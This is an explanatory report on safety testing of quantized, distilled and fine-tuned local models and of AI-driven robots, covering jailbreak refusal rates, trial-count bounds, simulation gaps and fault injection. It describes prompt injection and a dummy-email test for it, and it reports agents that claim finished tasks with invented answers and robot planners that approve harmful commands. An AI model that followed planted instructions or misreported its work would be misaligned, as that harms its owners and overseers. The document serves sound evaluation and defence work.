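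In *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?*, Kaya (2026) compared 4-bit builds of three chat models, each with 3 to 4 billion parameters, with their 16-bit parents. One test used 400 *jailbreak* prompts, which are worded to get around refusals. Llama-3.2-3B fulfilled 45.0 percent of them at 16 bits and 34.8 percent at 4 bits. The 4-bit build also refused more harmless requests written in the same style (15.2 percent instead of 9.5), so its lower rate may not mean it is safer. In another test, where each reply had already begun to comply, the 4-bit build of Qwen2.5-3B continued into harmful content for 24.2 percent of requests, compared with 18.0 percent for its parent. Qwen3-4B showed no significant change in either test.

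Kaya then tested whether any disturbance of the same size would cause the same shift. Adding random noise, or shuffling the real rounding errors among neighbouring parameters, moved the models by several points in either direction but by almost nothing on average. Doubling the real errors produced a larger shift in the original direction. The change therefore depends on exactly how a program rounds each parameter, so two 4-bit builds of one model can differ. Q4_K_M, a common 4-bit format of the program llama.cpp, shifted neither Llama-3.2-3B nor Qwen2.5-3B.

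Refusals fall much further in some builds. *Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization* (Kadadekar, 2026) tested 51 builds of six models with up to about 7 billion parameters. In ten builds, refusals fell by 11 to 68 percentage points, while a standard score of text quality fell by about 2 points at most. The largest drop was in Llama-3.2-1B compressed with GPTQ, a method that uses sample text to choose the rounded values, and that build's quality score rose. Seven of the ten builds used GPTQ or a related method called AWQ. When an AI judge counted the refusals, the refusal rate changed by no more than 2.7 points in any Q4_K_M build.

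Kadadekar recorded a 23-point drop in refusals for Llama-3.2-3B with AWQ, but Kaya found no significant change in the same model. They used different prompts, and two programs that both use the label "AWQ" may round the parameters differently. Someone who downloads an AWQ file can't tell from these results whether it will refuse less often than the original model.

Compression can have little effect on safety when results are averaged over many models. *Measurement Artifacts in Trustworthiness Evaluations of Quantized Small Language Models* (Abbas, Zia and Windridge, 2026) tested eight models with under 2 billion parameters on 520 harmful instructions. After the automatic grading was corrected against human labels, average harmful compliance was 28.0 percent at 16 bits and 30.6 percent at 4 bits. That average includes SmolLM2-1.7B, which failed to refuse 18.5 percentage points more often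 at 4 bits. Compression can also matter less than the choice of model. In *The Effect of Quantization on Clinical Benchmarks* (2026), five models at 16 bits refused between 10.2 and 74.9 percent of harmful medical requests, while compressing Qwen2.5-7B to 4 bits lowered its refusal rate from 37.3 to 30.7 percent.

Eight-bit builds seem safer where memory allows. Kaya found no significant shift in any of them, and in the tests by Abbas and colleagues, the only model that changed significantly began to refuse more.

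### Distilled, pruned and fine-tuned models

More training can weaken a model's refusals even if the training data contain nothing harmful. In *Understanding the Role of Prompt Template in Knowledge Distillation for Safety Alignment*, Budathoki, Dhakal and colleagues (2026) took three small models that already refused harmful requests and distilled larger models into them using about 15,000 ordinary instructions. The share of requests that Llama-3.2-3B fulfilled rose from 12.2 to 39.8 percent on HarmBench, a standard set of harmful prompts. On another set, SORRY-Bench, Gemma-2-2B's share rose from 16.0 to 51.4 percent. All three models stayed below 6 percent on the blunter requests of AdvBench, so a tester who used only that set would have missed most of the damage.

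The format of the training text made a large difference. Chat models use markers, called a *chat template*, to separate the user's words from the model's. When Budathoki and colleagues left the markers out during distillation, Gemma's figure on SORRY-Bench rose only to 19.2 percent. They attribute the damage mainly to the small model's use of the template, but Gemma's large rise appeared only when both models used it. Distillation can improve some behaviour while harming other behaviour. *Does Reasoning Preserve Alignment?* (2026) reports that distilled models gave stereotyped answers to harmless prompts more than twice as often as ordinary instruction-trained models, but leaked private information less in most tests.

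*Pruning* removes parts of a network to make it smaller, and developers often follow it with distillation to recover some of the lost skill. *Quantization Thresholds Replicate, Failure Modes Do Not* (Prejzner, 2026) compared the Polish model Bielik-11B with a pruned and distilled 7-billion-parameter descendant. With both quantized to 3 bits, the parent completed 71.6 percent of 67 tool-use tasks and the descendant completed 46.3 percent. Six tasks required the model to use the first city in a list that a tool returned, even if another looked more sensible. At 8 bits, the parent got all six right and the descendant got none.

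Researchers have tested ordinary fine-tuning more often. For *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025), Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues produced 150 versions of Llama-3.2-1B and Mistral-7B, fine-tuned on two general instruction sets that contained no safety-related questions. Both models complied with substantially more harmful requests after training on either set. Compliance also varied by chance. Five training runs that differed only in their random starting number produced models that fulfilled between 73 and 82 percent of harmful requests. A developer who tests a model from one run and releases one from another therefore can't assume that the test results still apply.

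Other parent models lose less safety when fine-tuned. In *Efficiency vs. Alignment*, Taraghi, Pequignot and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned four models with 7 to 8 billion parameters on harmless conversations and tested 235 variants. Llama was comparatively stable and Qwen became slightly safer, while Gemma's safety declined the most. A clinic that adapts a model to its own work can't assume it will stay safe. In *JMedEthicBench* (2026), a test of medical safety in Japanese, medical fine-tuning lowered Qwen3-8B's score from 5.60 to 4.50. *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control* (2026) found one medically fine-tuned model that was consistently safer than its parent and several that were less safe.

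Researchers modified most of these models themselves. *Safety Direction Adapter* (Han and Takahashi, 2026) tested models that other people had published. Eight relatives of Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct scored on average 4.9 points lower on safety than that model, with results ranging from 17.5 points lower to 6.2 points higher. The base model, which had never had the instruction training, had the largest loss. Excluding that model, the average loss is about 3.1 points, and the remaining seven include variants that their makers had intentionally made less safe, which anyone who holds a model's open weights can do.

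### Comparing a build with its parent

A tester should first establish exactly what is running. "Llama 3B, 4-bit" describes many different files, so the tester should record the file's *hash*, a short code computed from its contents that changes if any part of the file changes. The tester should also record the version of the program that runs the model, the chat template, the standing instructions, the tools, and settings such as the maximum text length and how randomly the program chooses words.

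The tester then connects the build to the tools it will use, but with copies of the files and a dummy mail account. The tester also gives the parent the same tasks, with the same tools and settings. If the parent doesn't fit on the laptop, the tester can rent a server for an afternoon or use an 8-bit build as a stand-in.

Testers should compare the compressed model with the original task by task. Of Kaya's 400 jailbreak prompts, Llama-3.2-3B fulfilled 54 only at 16 bits and 13 only at 4 bits. If rounding made the model no more or less likely to fulfill these prompts overall, the 67 changes would split about evenly, and a split this lopsided would almost never occur by chance. The 4-bit version fulfilled fewer prompts, by (54 − 13) ÷ 400, or about 10 percentage points. Individual changes are much weaker evidence. In one test, Kaya's 8-bit versions produced a different verdict on 3 to 10 percent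 of prompts, with no significant change in the overall rate. So a user who finds one harmful request that the compressed version answers and the original refuses hasn't yet shown that compression weakened the model's refusals.

Grading can show a difference between parent and build that isn't there. Abbas and colleagues first used a program that looked for typical refusal phrases in the first 200 characters of each reply. In a sample that deliberately included its known weak points, the program found only a third of the refusals that people had marked. It missed some because one family of models wrote apostrophes in a form it didn't recognise, and others because the refusal came after a long preamble. One model's result on the same multiple-choice questions rose 9.8 points or fell 13.6 after compression, depending on how the researchers scored the answers. Parent and build therefore need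 the same grader, and a person should read a sample of replies, particularly those where the two differ.

Even the order of the prompts can change a model's replies. Programs often process several requests at once to save time, and with one 8-bit method that Abbas and colleagues tested, the replies depend on how the prompts are grouped. When the team regrouped the same prompts, only 4 percent of SmolLM2-1.7B's 8-bit replies stayed word for word the same. An agent on a laptop usually handles one request at a time, so its test should too.

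The tester should decide how large a change is acceptable before seeing any results. Kaya treated shifts within 5 points as equivalent, and Kadadekar flagged drops in refusal of 10 points or more. Both thresholds may be too high for an agent with access to a company's accounts.

A change to the setup can make the results out of date even if the model file stays the same. Many programs can also quantize the model's working memory. In *Alignment Collapse Under KV Cache Quantization* (2026), doing this at 8 bits hardly affected refusals, but at 2 bits DeepSeek-7B's refusal rate on HarmBench fell from 51.9 to 16.6 percent. Repeating every test after every update would be impractical, so the effort should depend on what changed:

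| Change | Reason to retest | What to repeat |
|---|---|---|
| New weights: another bit width, conversion program or fine-tune | Refusals fell by up to 68 points in Kadadekar's builds | The full comparison with the parent |
| New runtime version or compressed working memory | Refusals can collapse with the same model file | A fixed set of refusal and tool tasks, and the full comparison if results move |
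| New template, standing instructions or randomness setting | More randomness raised harmful compliance in the Llama models of Fraser and colleagues, but not clearly in Mistral | The same fixed set |
| New tool, account or permission | A mistake that was harmless may now be irreversible | All agent tasks that could use the new access |

The record should also list what nobody tested. Kadadekar names privacy leaks, attacks spread over several turns, and languages other than English. A later user can then see that a build with good results has, for example, never received an instruction in Polish. The maker of a locked phone can do all this before each update, because it knows which build every phone will receive. On a laptop the job falls to whoever installs the agent. (A robot needs physical trials as well.)

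### Small models as agents

An agent can understand a task and still get the command wrong. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026), a review of agent failures, found that errors in tool calls cluster in function names and the values passed to functions. A format check misses a wrong value in the right format, like the project owner in the Gemma 4 trial, so the tester needs the correct answer for every value.

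Errors also spread from one step to the next. *Invocation-Level Reliability of Tool-Using Agents* (2026) separates the effect of longer text from the effect of earlier mistakes in long tasks. In one run, the tester replaces the agent's history with a correct one before each step. In the other, the agent continues from its own earlier steps, including any mistakes. The gap between the two success rates shows how much early mistakes reduce later success. If the gap is large, checking the first few steps of a task may help more than using a slightly better model.

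Heavy compression can stop an agent from working. Prejzner tested three models at six levels of precision, and all three collapsed between 3 and 2 bits. Bielik-11B fell from 71.6 to 4.5 percent of tasks completed, and its 7-billion-parameter descendant from 46.3 to 14.9 percent. In 37 of its 64 failures at 2 bits, the larger model stopped at the first step and gave an invented answer. The smaller one typically continued for several steps and produced thousands of tokens before failing. An owner would probably notice the rambling but could mistake an invented answer for a finished task. The test should therefore check which calls the agent made and what changed in the files, and ignore its claim to be done.

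An early version of Prejzner's scoring marked answers wrong if the model had rounded a number along the way, which made the collapse appear to start between 4 and 3 bits. Another rule failed models for using a tool even though nobody had told them not to.

Models compressed to 4 bits can perform well. *When Agents Fail to Act* (2026) reports that Qwen2.5 with 14 billion parameters succeeded in 96.6 to 97.4 percent of tool-use tests, and the 32-billion-parameter version succeeded in all of them. According to the survey *Small Language Models for Agentic Systems* (2025), small models often match larger ones when each tool has a precise description and software checks every call. Testing a system without the checks it normally uses would underestimate its performance.

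Agents also read web pages, emails and other text that other people wrote. If that text contains an instruction, such as to forward a file, the agent may follow it as if it came from the agent's owner. This is called *prompt injection*. Most of the refusal tests above don't measure it, because their harmful requests come from the user, but Han and Takahashi did include 251 injection prompts in their safety score.

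To test whether an agent follows instructions planted in what it reads, an owner can ask it to summarise an email containing an instruction to send a dummy file to a test address, then check whether the agent sent it. The owner should vary the instruction's wording and position, and plant it in every kind of content the agent reads. The agent should also summarise the same email without the planted text. A weak model may fail to send the file only because it can't operate the mail tool, so it would look resistant until someone installed a better build.

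### How much a clean test proves

Suppose an agent fails on a fraction p of its tasks. The chance that it completes n independent trials without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95 percent upper bound is the value of p at which this chance is 5 percent:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so

p ≈ 3 ÷ n.

If the true failure rate were higher than this, the chance of seeing no failures in n trials would be less than 5 percent.

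With 3,000 clean trials, the bound is 1 failure in 1,000 tasks. An office whose agents do 5,000 tasks a day could still have five failures a day. The true number may be zero, but the test can't show that. Lowering the bound to one failure a day would take 15,000 clean trials. A single failure in the original 3,000 would raise it to about 4.7 ÷ 3,000, or eight failures a day. At 30 seconds per task, 3,000 trials take 25 hours, so a laptop can run them over a weekend. For a phone maker with a million phones each doing one task a day, the same bound allows 1,000 failures a day.

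The rule also means that a model with a perfect score may still sometimes fail. *When Agents Fail to Act* used 1,980 test instances in total. Even if the 32-billion-parameter model with the perfect score had passed all of them, its failure rate could still be as high as about 1 in 660.

The formula assumes that the trials are independent, but in agent tests they often aren't. With randomness switched off, a model may give the same reply each time. Kaya regenerated 100 replies from each of two models and got identical text every time, so 3,000 runs of one prompt can amount to a single trial. Tasks made from one template are only partly independent. For groups of m similar tasks whose results have a correlation of ρ, a common approximation divides the number of trials by 1 + (m − 1)ρ. If the 3,000 tasks are 300 templates with ten variations each, and ρ is 0.5, they count as about 545 trials.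 The bound is then 1 in 180, or 27 failures a day.

The trials must also resemble real use. A test of short English emails provides no bound for long German ones or for deliberate attacks. An attacker doesn't pick inputs at random, and can keep trying until one works, then send it to every copy of the build.

### Who can test thousands of variants

Taraghi and colleagues retrieved records of 834,963 models from Hugging Face, of which 50,465 were small add-ons that adapt another model. Han and Takahashi found about 2,700 published derivatives of four small models. Their test set has 12,538 prompts, so running it on all 2,700 would produce about 34 million answers to grade. They selected 14 models for their main study, favouring well-documented ones, which probably leaves out the most careless uploads.

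The original developer has the best tests but no control over what others publish. The person who made a variant knows how they trained it but may lack the money or desire to test it. Sokhansanj suggests distributing oversight across the open-source community, which could spread the work but wouldn't ensure that anyone takes on the dull or unpleasant cases. A hosting site is probably in the best position to organise testing, since it has the files and the download counts. It could link results to a file's hash, so that they would also appear on identical copies with other names.

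The site could begin with a quick screen. Kadadekar's screen measures how much the wording of a build's refusals differs from its parent's. It cleared 23 of 45 builds and flagged all ten dangerous ones for full testing. But Kadadekar tuned the screen on those same builds, and with only ten dangerous ones, the lower bound Kadadekar gives for the share it catches is 72 percent.

Sampling builds by download count would direct the remaining effort to the ones most people get and catch mistakes in widely used conversions early. But download counts are a rough measure of use. A company may download a file once and install it on thousands of machines, while an automated system may fetch the same file every night. A page that offers one model at several bit widths may have a single count for all of them. Private fine-tunes and files that people compress at home don't appear in the counts, and a variant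 made for fraud can do harm with very few downloads.

Testing a random sample of the less popular models would cover part of this gap. If a tester drew 300 of the 50,465 add-ons at random and found none with a serious loss of safety, the upper bound under the 3/n rule would be 1 percent, so up to about 500 add-ons could still have one.

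## Testing robots driven by AI models

A tester can check whether a laptop agent deletes the wrong folder by giving it copies of some files and seeing what is left. Testing a robot takes a real room, real objects and someone to put everything back afterwards, and more can go wrong. For example, a household robot asked to bring a kitchen knife to the table may fail to notice that the only person there is a toddler. It may correctly take the knife to an adult but swing the blade past someone's face on the way. Or one of its cameras may freeze while it is carrying the knife across the kitchen.

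A robot that avoids one of these failures can still have the others, so testers need to ask three separate questions:

| Question | Main test | What the tester measures | What the test can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the robot understand that an instruction is dangerous? | Questions about texts, pictures and videos | How often the model's answers match human judgement | Everything about the movement itself |
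| Does it move safely? | Simulation, then trials on the robot | Collisions, force, distance from people | In simulation, how real materials behave; in trials, rare events |
| Does the whole system stay safe when a part fails? | *Fault injection*, in which the tester breaks parts on purpose | How soon the robot stops, and in what position | Faults that nobody thought of |

Most published results are about understanding, probably because a computer can put thousands of questions to a model overnight.

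### Questions about danger

Researchers warn in GRASP Lab's *What it will take to make AI-enabled robots safer* that the weaknesses of language models can carry over to the robots they control. The best-known question-based tests for robots are Google DeepMind's ASIMOV benchmarks, which began in March 2025. An item in the first version gives the model a picture, some context and an instruction, and the model judges whether the instruction is desirable. According to TensorFlow's *asimov multimodal manual val*, people photographed and wrote 59 of the items so that only the picture reveals the answer. For example, an instruction to put a cup in the microwave would be harmless if the cup were china but dangerous if it were metal.

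Google DeepMind released a larger version, ASIMOV-2.0, together with the robot models in *Gemini Robotics 1.5* (2025). It has three parts:

- In ASIMOV-Injury, the model reads about situations based on real injury records and judges how likely and how severe an injury would be.
- In ASIMOV-Constraints, it receives the limits of a particular robot body, such as its reach or the force it may apply, and has to respect them.
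- In ASIMOV-Video, it watches generated videos in which a safe scene turns into an unsafe one, and has to recognise the danger as it develops.

Models did badly at first. *ARC* (2026), a proposal for certifying robots, summarises the main result: every leading model broke the constraints at least 30 percent of the time when it had to consider a robot's limits, physics and pictures together. The models included GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.1, all from 2025.

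Newer models score much higher on related tests. *Gemini Robotics 2* (Utomo, 2026), a review on a software vendor's blog, copied these scores from charts Google published in July 2026. "ER" models are Google's planners.

| Model | Following safety instructions | Detecting people within 1 metre |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini Robotics ER 1.6 (April 2026) | 47.2% | 51.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 91.4% | 83.4% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 95.9% | 77.1% |
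| Gemini Robotics ER 2 (July 2026) | 97.9% | 93.0% |

For about three months, Google's specialised robot planner was worse at following safety instructions than general models, so it was not the safer choice for people building robots.

The jump to ER 2 is harder to interpret. The ASIMOV-2.0 team also developed a training method that teaches models to reason about a robot's limits, and reported leading results on constraint tests in *ASIMOV Benchmarkv2*. Some of the improvement may therefore come from practice on this kind of question. Google wrote the tests, trained the models and reported the scores, so independent tests with new questions would be more informative than another score from Google.

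Even a perfect score would be little evidence of how the robot will move. A model may answer correctly that the robot mustn't press harder than 50 newtons (roughly the weight of 5 kilograms), but the actual force depends on the joint angles that another model outputs and on what the hand touches. Timing is also a problem. In one of Google's video tests, the model has to identify when something happens, such as when a cup is full enough to stop pouring coffee. ER 2 was right 91.3 percent of the time and off by an average of 0.96 seconds, which is long enough to overfill a cup.

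Utomo adds that the streaming version of ER 2 accepts at most one picture per second. A person walking at 1.5 metres per second could go from outside the one-metre zone to touching the robot between two pictures. Testing how well the model recognises people in pictures wouldn't reveal this risk.

### Testing the planner's decisions

ASIMOV-Agentic, which Google released with Gemini Robotics 2 in July 2026, is closer to real operation. It tests whether the planner safely uses its tools for carrying out a task, which include the vision-language-action model (VLA). Google lists four abilities: enforcing safety constraints, monitoring the surroundings, judging whether a task is physically possible, and asking a person when something is unclear. One of Parada's examples is refusing an unsafe tool call.

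A planner that refused everything would never make an unsafe call, so a planner's refusals have to be judged together with its success on harmless tasks. Requests for help have to be judged the same way. A robot that asks before every step is safe, but its owner will soon start approving requests without checking them.

Google published the test data, but its announcements don't include ASIMOV-Agentic scores. In the ER 2 model card, Google DeepMind (2026) refers readers to a separate safety report for the results. *ARC* calls the benchmark necessary but insufficient, because it evaluates a model under test conditions and doesn't determine what a specific robot may do at a specific site. The planner's results also don't apply to a robot that works offline with only its on-board VLA.

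In November 2026 Google added ASIMOV-Jailbreak, a set of prompts that disguise unsafe requests. Infobae's *Google prueba robot humanoide en fábricas de Mercedes-Benz* (2026) reports that Gemini 4 Argon, the language model that now supervises the robot's decisions, resisted 99.5 percent of them, compared with 82 percent for ER 2. UA.News' *Google DeepMind unveils Gemini Robotics 2.5 for robots*, which relays an Ars Technica report, gives 98.8 and 73.5 percent, perhaps because the articles use different scoring methods. Both report that Argon did much better than ER 2 but that some attacks worked. UA.News puts the number of prompts at 1,500, so a rate of 98.8 percent would mean that 18 succeeded, when an attacker needs only one.

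### What outsiders found

Robocurve, a company that tests robots, says laboratories mostly evaluate their own robots. It has a commercial interest in saying so, but the ASIMOV results are consistent with this claim. Independent tests are fewer and have generally produced less favorable results.

Lindahl (2025), writing for Carnegie Mellon University's Robotics Institute, describes a study that tested the answers of language models proposed for use in robots, without having any robot act on them. The models overwhelmingly approved a command to take away a person's wheelchair, crutch or cane. Several also judged it acceptable or feasible for a robot to threaten office workers with a kitchen knife. *Robots powered by popular AI models risk encouraging discrimination and violence*, from King's College London, reports that the researchers concluded a language model shouldn't be the only system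 controlling a robot.

Other benchmarks test plans. In SafeAgentBench, an agent must build a plan from 17 high-level actions. Testers can then run the plan in a simulated home or assess its meaning. The survey *Vision-Language-Action Safety* (2026) reports that the most cautious of eight agents refused only 10 percent of openly hazardous tasks. SafeAgentBench dates from late 2024, and newer models may do better.

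According to the survey, many agents tested on *AGENTSAFE* (2025), a benchmark inspired by Asimov's fictional laws of robotics, noticed a hazard and then made an unsafe plan anyway. This matters for judging today's scores, because an agent like that could do well on questions about pictures and still do badly in a kitchen. Testers also have to check the steps along the way, because a robot that leaves a cloth on a hot stove and later removes it may still end with a tidy kitchen.

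Robocurve has tested how AI-controlled robots respond to dangerous instructions. In one test, the researchers placed a baby doll next to a baguette and asked the robot to stab the object that wasn't the bread. The instruction is odd but doesn't mention a child, so the model has to look at the objects to identify the target. According to Știrile ProTV's *Google își antrenează roboții cu inteligență artificială să nu rănească bebelușii*, the robots exceeded the accepted level of risk in 27 percent of tests.

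A model that refused one dangerous task sometimes carried out another. Mehr News Agency's *روبات جدید گوگل آسیب نرساندن به کودکان را میآموزد*, citing the Telegraph, reports that Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash declined to stab the doll but put a can on a lit stove and a tool into a toaster. Stabbing a baby may resemble what safety training covers, while putting a can on a stove may look like cooking. The press reports don't give the number of trials, so the 27 percent is a rough figure. The uneven refusals matter more, because a tester can't assume that a model that refuses one shocking instruction will also refuse less obviously dangerous ones.

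### Reading the On-Device 2 model card

The model card for Gemini Robotics On-Device 2 shows how much a builder can learn about a robot's movement from a developer's documents. Its main results are final success rates of 53.3 percent on the SO101 arm and 75.6 percent on the Dexmate robot.

Google DeepMind doesn't state how many trials these figures rest on. The four Dexmate results in the card (13.3, 24.4, 33.3 and 75.6 percent) are all possible with 45 attempts, but not with any smaller number. If there were 45, the true success rate behind the 75.6 percent result could plausibly be between about 61 and 86 percent. That is precise enough to show that the new model beats the old one, but 45 attempts are too few to establish much about safety. Even if the robot had never hit anything, its collision rate could still be about 1 in 15.

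Google DeepMind says it ran safety evaluations on specific robots, measuring collision rates, quality of motion, and robustness in situations unlike the training data. It gives no figures for any of these, so a builder learns what to measure but can't tell whether the model is good enough, or even which robots Google tested for collisions. Google's *Gemini Robotics On-Device Model Card* (2025), written for the first version, also gave no safety figures, but it listed risks, including new jailbreaks aimed at robot models.

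The 2026 card also describes the model as low-risk for ordinary harmful content because it outputs only physical actions. That is fair for hate speech, but when a VLA is given a harmful instruction, the harm comes from its movements. The model also can't explain why it refuses an instruction, because it doesn't produce text.

The card leaves out mobile robots, so a builder who mounts the same arms on a wheeled base has no test results for the new ways the robot can fail, such as driving into someone while reaching. Besides a reasoning model, Google recommends adding controllers that handle collisions, balance and force, and safety mechanisms specific to the hardware. This is sensible, but it means that tests of the VLA alone don't cover the complete robot a customer will buy. In practice, the builder will have to test the whole combination.

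Google has published some movement results for a different model, Gemini Robotics 2.5, which checks its reasoning for hazards while the robot acts. Infobae reports that with this model, safe completion of tasks rose by 33 percent near obstacles and 43 percent near people. These numbers are hard to use without the starting values. Rises from 60 to 80 percent and from 30 to 40 percent are both gains of a third, but a robot at 40 percent would still fail to finish safely more often than not. According to UA.News, Gemini Robotics 2.5 runs on cloud servers, so these gains should not be attributed to the on-board model.

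Google DeepMind's *Responsibly advancing AI and robotics* describes its detection of people as "not a guaranteed safety-rated system", and Google doesn't present it as a substitute for ordinary machine safety. ER 2's score of 93.0 percent supports that caution. If that error rate carried over to a workplace, a robot that people approached 20 times in a shift would misjudge one or two of those approaches. The real figure could be better, because the robot sees each person in several pictures and some errors may be false alarms. It could be worse in bad light.

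### How far to trust a simulator

Simulation is the cheapest way to test movement. A computer can run thousands of trials at once, including ones where the robot hits a child, without hurting anyone. VLA-Arena, an open benchmark from 2025, has 60 tasks at its easiest level, and safety is one of its categories, according to Claru's *VLA-Arena Dataset*.

A simulator only approximates the world, so a VLA can succeed in simulation and fail in reality, or the reverse. The motion of hard objects in free space is fairly easy to calculate. Friction, wet surfaces, cloth and soft skin are much harder to model, and these determine what happens when a hand grips something. Simulated people also tend to behave more predictably than real ones.

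Google has measured something close to this gap. It tested how well its planners direct three different executors: a VLA on a real robot, a VLA in simulation, and a person who controls a robot remotely. Utomo gives these results:

| Executor | ER 1.6 | ER 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Person controlling a robot | 63.6% | 74.0% |
| VLA on a real robot | 48.6% | 60.0% |
| VLA in simulation | 37.4% | 42.9% |

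The simulation gave the lowest scores, 17 points below the real robot for ER 2, and showed only about half of the improvement between versions. The tasks may have differed between the three set-ups, which would explain part of the gap. A developer who relied on the simulation would still have picked the better planner. When a person controlled the movements, a quarter of the tasks still failed, so a better VLA alone wouldn't have fixed everything.

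A tester can correct for the gap by running some tasks both ways. Suppose a robot succeeds in 70 percent of 200 real trials, while the simulator gives 80 percent for the same tasks. The tester then runs thousands more in simulation and subtracts ten points from the result:

estimated real rate = simulated rate over many tasks + average of (real − simulated) over the paired tasks

The correction reduces the number of real trials more when the simulator tends to fail on the same tasks as the robot. If the paired simulator and robot results have a correlation of ρ, a carefully weighted version of the correction needs about (1 − ρ²) times as many real trials as testing on the robot alone, for the same precision. A correlation of 0.7 cuts the real trials by about half, while a correlation of 0.3 cuts them by only 9 percent.

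The method is least useful for rare, serious failures. If one task in 100,000 ends in a dangerous collision, 200 paired trials will almost certainly contain none, so the tester can't check whether the simulator would have predicted it. Running more simulations doesn't solve this. Infobae reports that Google used Argon to generate thousands of simulations from a real scene, which should help with training, but any mistake in how the simulator handles a slippery floor will be in all of them.

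Performance can also drop when a robot moves from the laboratory to the workplace. Apptronik tested its humanoid in two Mercedes-Benz factories, where it sorted metal brackets and succeeded 96 percent of the time. The company's head said the models moved from the laboratory to the factories with very little loss of performance. The result is encouraging for sorting brackets, but it is weaker evidence of how the robot would perform in a home, where objects aren't arranged in bins.

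### Breaking parts on purpose

In fault injection, the tester makes a chosen part fail at a chosen moment and records what the robot does. The fault might be a dead camera, a late command, a wrong joint reading or a lost connection to an online planner. Partial failures are often worse than complete ones. Software can easily detect a black picture, but a frozen camera that keeps sending its last good picture looks normal, so the robot can hit something that has since moved into its path.

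The danger of a fault depends as much on when it happens as on what it is. Losing the connection is harmless while a robot stands still with empty hands, but it can be dangerous while a humanoid carries hot soup down a step. The tester should therefore try each fault at several points in a task, first in simulation and then on the robot, with dummies where people would stand.

Causing faults deliberately makes testing faster because testers don't have to wait for rare events. Suppose a camera freezes once in 1,000 hours of operation, and the robot responds dangerously to 1 freeze in 100. The robot would then respond dangerously about once in 100,000 hours. To show from ordinary operation that the rate is no higher, a tester would need about 300,000 hours without a dangerous event. Freezing the camera on purpose 300 times, at two minutes each, takes 10 hours. Saving this time depends on knowing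 how often cameras freeze and on having thought to test for freezes.

Google DeepMind mentions no fault injection in the On-Device 2 card, though its measure of robustness in unfamiliar situations may overlap with it. Robocurve's researchers did something similar when they deliberately blurred the camera pictures, and the share of tests in which robots exceeded the accepted risk rose from 27 to 88 percent. A robot should become more cautious when it can't see properly. Its camera lens can easily get dirty in a kitchen, without any attacker.

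### What 300,000 trials cost

A *clean* trial is one without a harmful event. A robot that drops a sock has failed at its task, but the trial may still be clean. *The case for physical AI safety* makes a related distinction between frequent failures and rare harms. It estimates that current robot models would fail at least 20 percent of the time, but treats those failures as a lesser concern because no one would buy such a robot. Its greater concern is models that do very well in tests and then cause unexpected harm. Because those harms are rare, they take the most trials to find.

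If 300,000 independent trials produced no harm, the 3/n rule would give 95 percent confidence that harm occurs in no more than 1 task in 100,000. Even at that rate, a thousand robots that each did 100 tasks a day could cause about one harmful event a day.

At two minutes per trial,

300,000 × 2 minutes = 600,000 minutes = 10,000 robot-hours.

Ten robots working day and night would need 1,000 hours, or about 42 days. With eight-hour working days, they would need 125 days. Two minutes per trial is optimistic if someone has to refill the cup or pick up the pieces of a broken one. If a single harmful event occurred, the same bound would require about 470,000 trials, or 65 days around the clock.

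A developer who updates the model every week can't finish such a test before the next version arrives. In one week, ten robots can do about 50,000 trials, which gives a bound of roughly 1 in 17,000. Finishing all 300,000 trials in a week would take 60 robots running nonstop.

Results for one task may not even carry over to a very similar one. According to Utomo, Google's larger VLA, Gemini Robotics 2, succeeded in 92 percent of attempts to unscrew a light bulb but only 36 percent of attempts to screw one in, with the same robot and hand. The 10,000 hours therefore cover only one fairly narrow set of tasks, on one type of robot, with one version of the model.

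### Getting by with fewer trials

Developers have three main ways to reduce this cost, and they save different amounts.

Reusing earlier evidence is the most tempting option because the trials already exist. It works well for parts that haven't changed, such as an arm or its brakes, but less well for a retrained VLA, which may pick up new behaviour, as Chen and colleagues' humanoid did. A tester might count each old trial as half a new one, but that weight would be a guess. At that weight, 300,000 old trials would still leave 150,000 new ones to run, which would take ten robots three weeks.

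Comparing the old and new models directly gives a better idea of how many of the old trial results to reuse. The developer can give both models the same recorded camera pictures, and the same random starting numbers if they use them, then compare the movements they produce. Old trials probably still apply where the movements nearly match, but the robot has to repeat them where the movements differ. The comparison only covers one chunk of movement at a time, because a robot that moves differently will see different pictures afterwards.

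Staged deployment lets developers collect evidence about safety from robots' ordinary work. If 100 robots each do 30 tasks an hour for eight hours a day, they complete 300,000 tasks in 12.5 days. One objection is that the public then takes part in the test. If the true rate of harm were 1 in 10,000 tasks, those 300,000 tasks would include about 30 harmful events. A developer who paused every robot after the first harmful event would, on average, do so on the first day, provided that somebody noticed and reported the event.

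Staging is therefore easiest to defend where mistakes do little harm. In the Mercedes-Benz pilot, the robot laid out brackets for people to assemble later, so they could catch a misplaced bracket before it went into a car. A narrow job also needs fewer kinds of trials. According to UA.News, Parada said developers have to choose between the greatest accuracy in particular situations and the ability to do many tasks. There is a strong case for gathering safety evidence by starting with the narrow robot and adding tasks one at a time.

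A fixed safety layer, a separate component that limits what the robot can do whatever the model outputs, saves the most testing time. Suppose the model proposes a dangerous movement in at most 1 task in 100, and the layer fails to stop at most 1 such movement in 1,000. If the two failures are independent, harm occurs in at most 1 task in 100,000. Showing the first limit takes about 300 trials in which the model proposes no dangerous movement. Showing the second takes about 3,000 trials in which the tester deliberately sends dangerous movements to the layer. Both sets of trials take 110 robot-hours in total, or 11 hours on ten robots. After an update to the model, only the 300 trials need repeating, as long as the new version doesn't propose kinds of movement that the layer hasn't been tested on.

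The weak point of this calculation is its assumption that the model and the layer fail independently. If both use the same camera, one dirty lens can make both fail, and multiplying their failure rates gives a figure that is far too low. A layer that has its own sensors, or that only caps speed and force, avoids most of this problem.

It makes sense, then, to rely on a fixed layer to prevent collisions and excessive force, and to use the expensive trials to test for hazards that layer can't detect. A robot that stays within limits on speed and force could still place a flammable can on a hot stove. Preventing that depends on the model's understanding of the scene, and Robocurve found that refusals were uneven when they depended on this understanding. A developer therefore has good reason to keep early robots away from stoves.

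## Limiting in advance what a local model can do

Before a robot acts, people can set limits on it, such as keeping it away from stoves, that work whichever model it runs. Such limits matter more for local models because nobody can control who uses a model once people have downloaded it.

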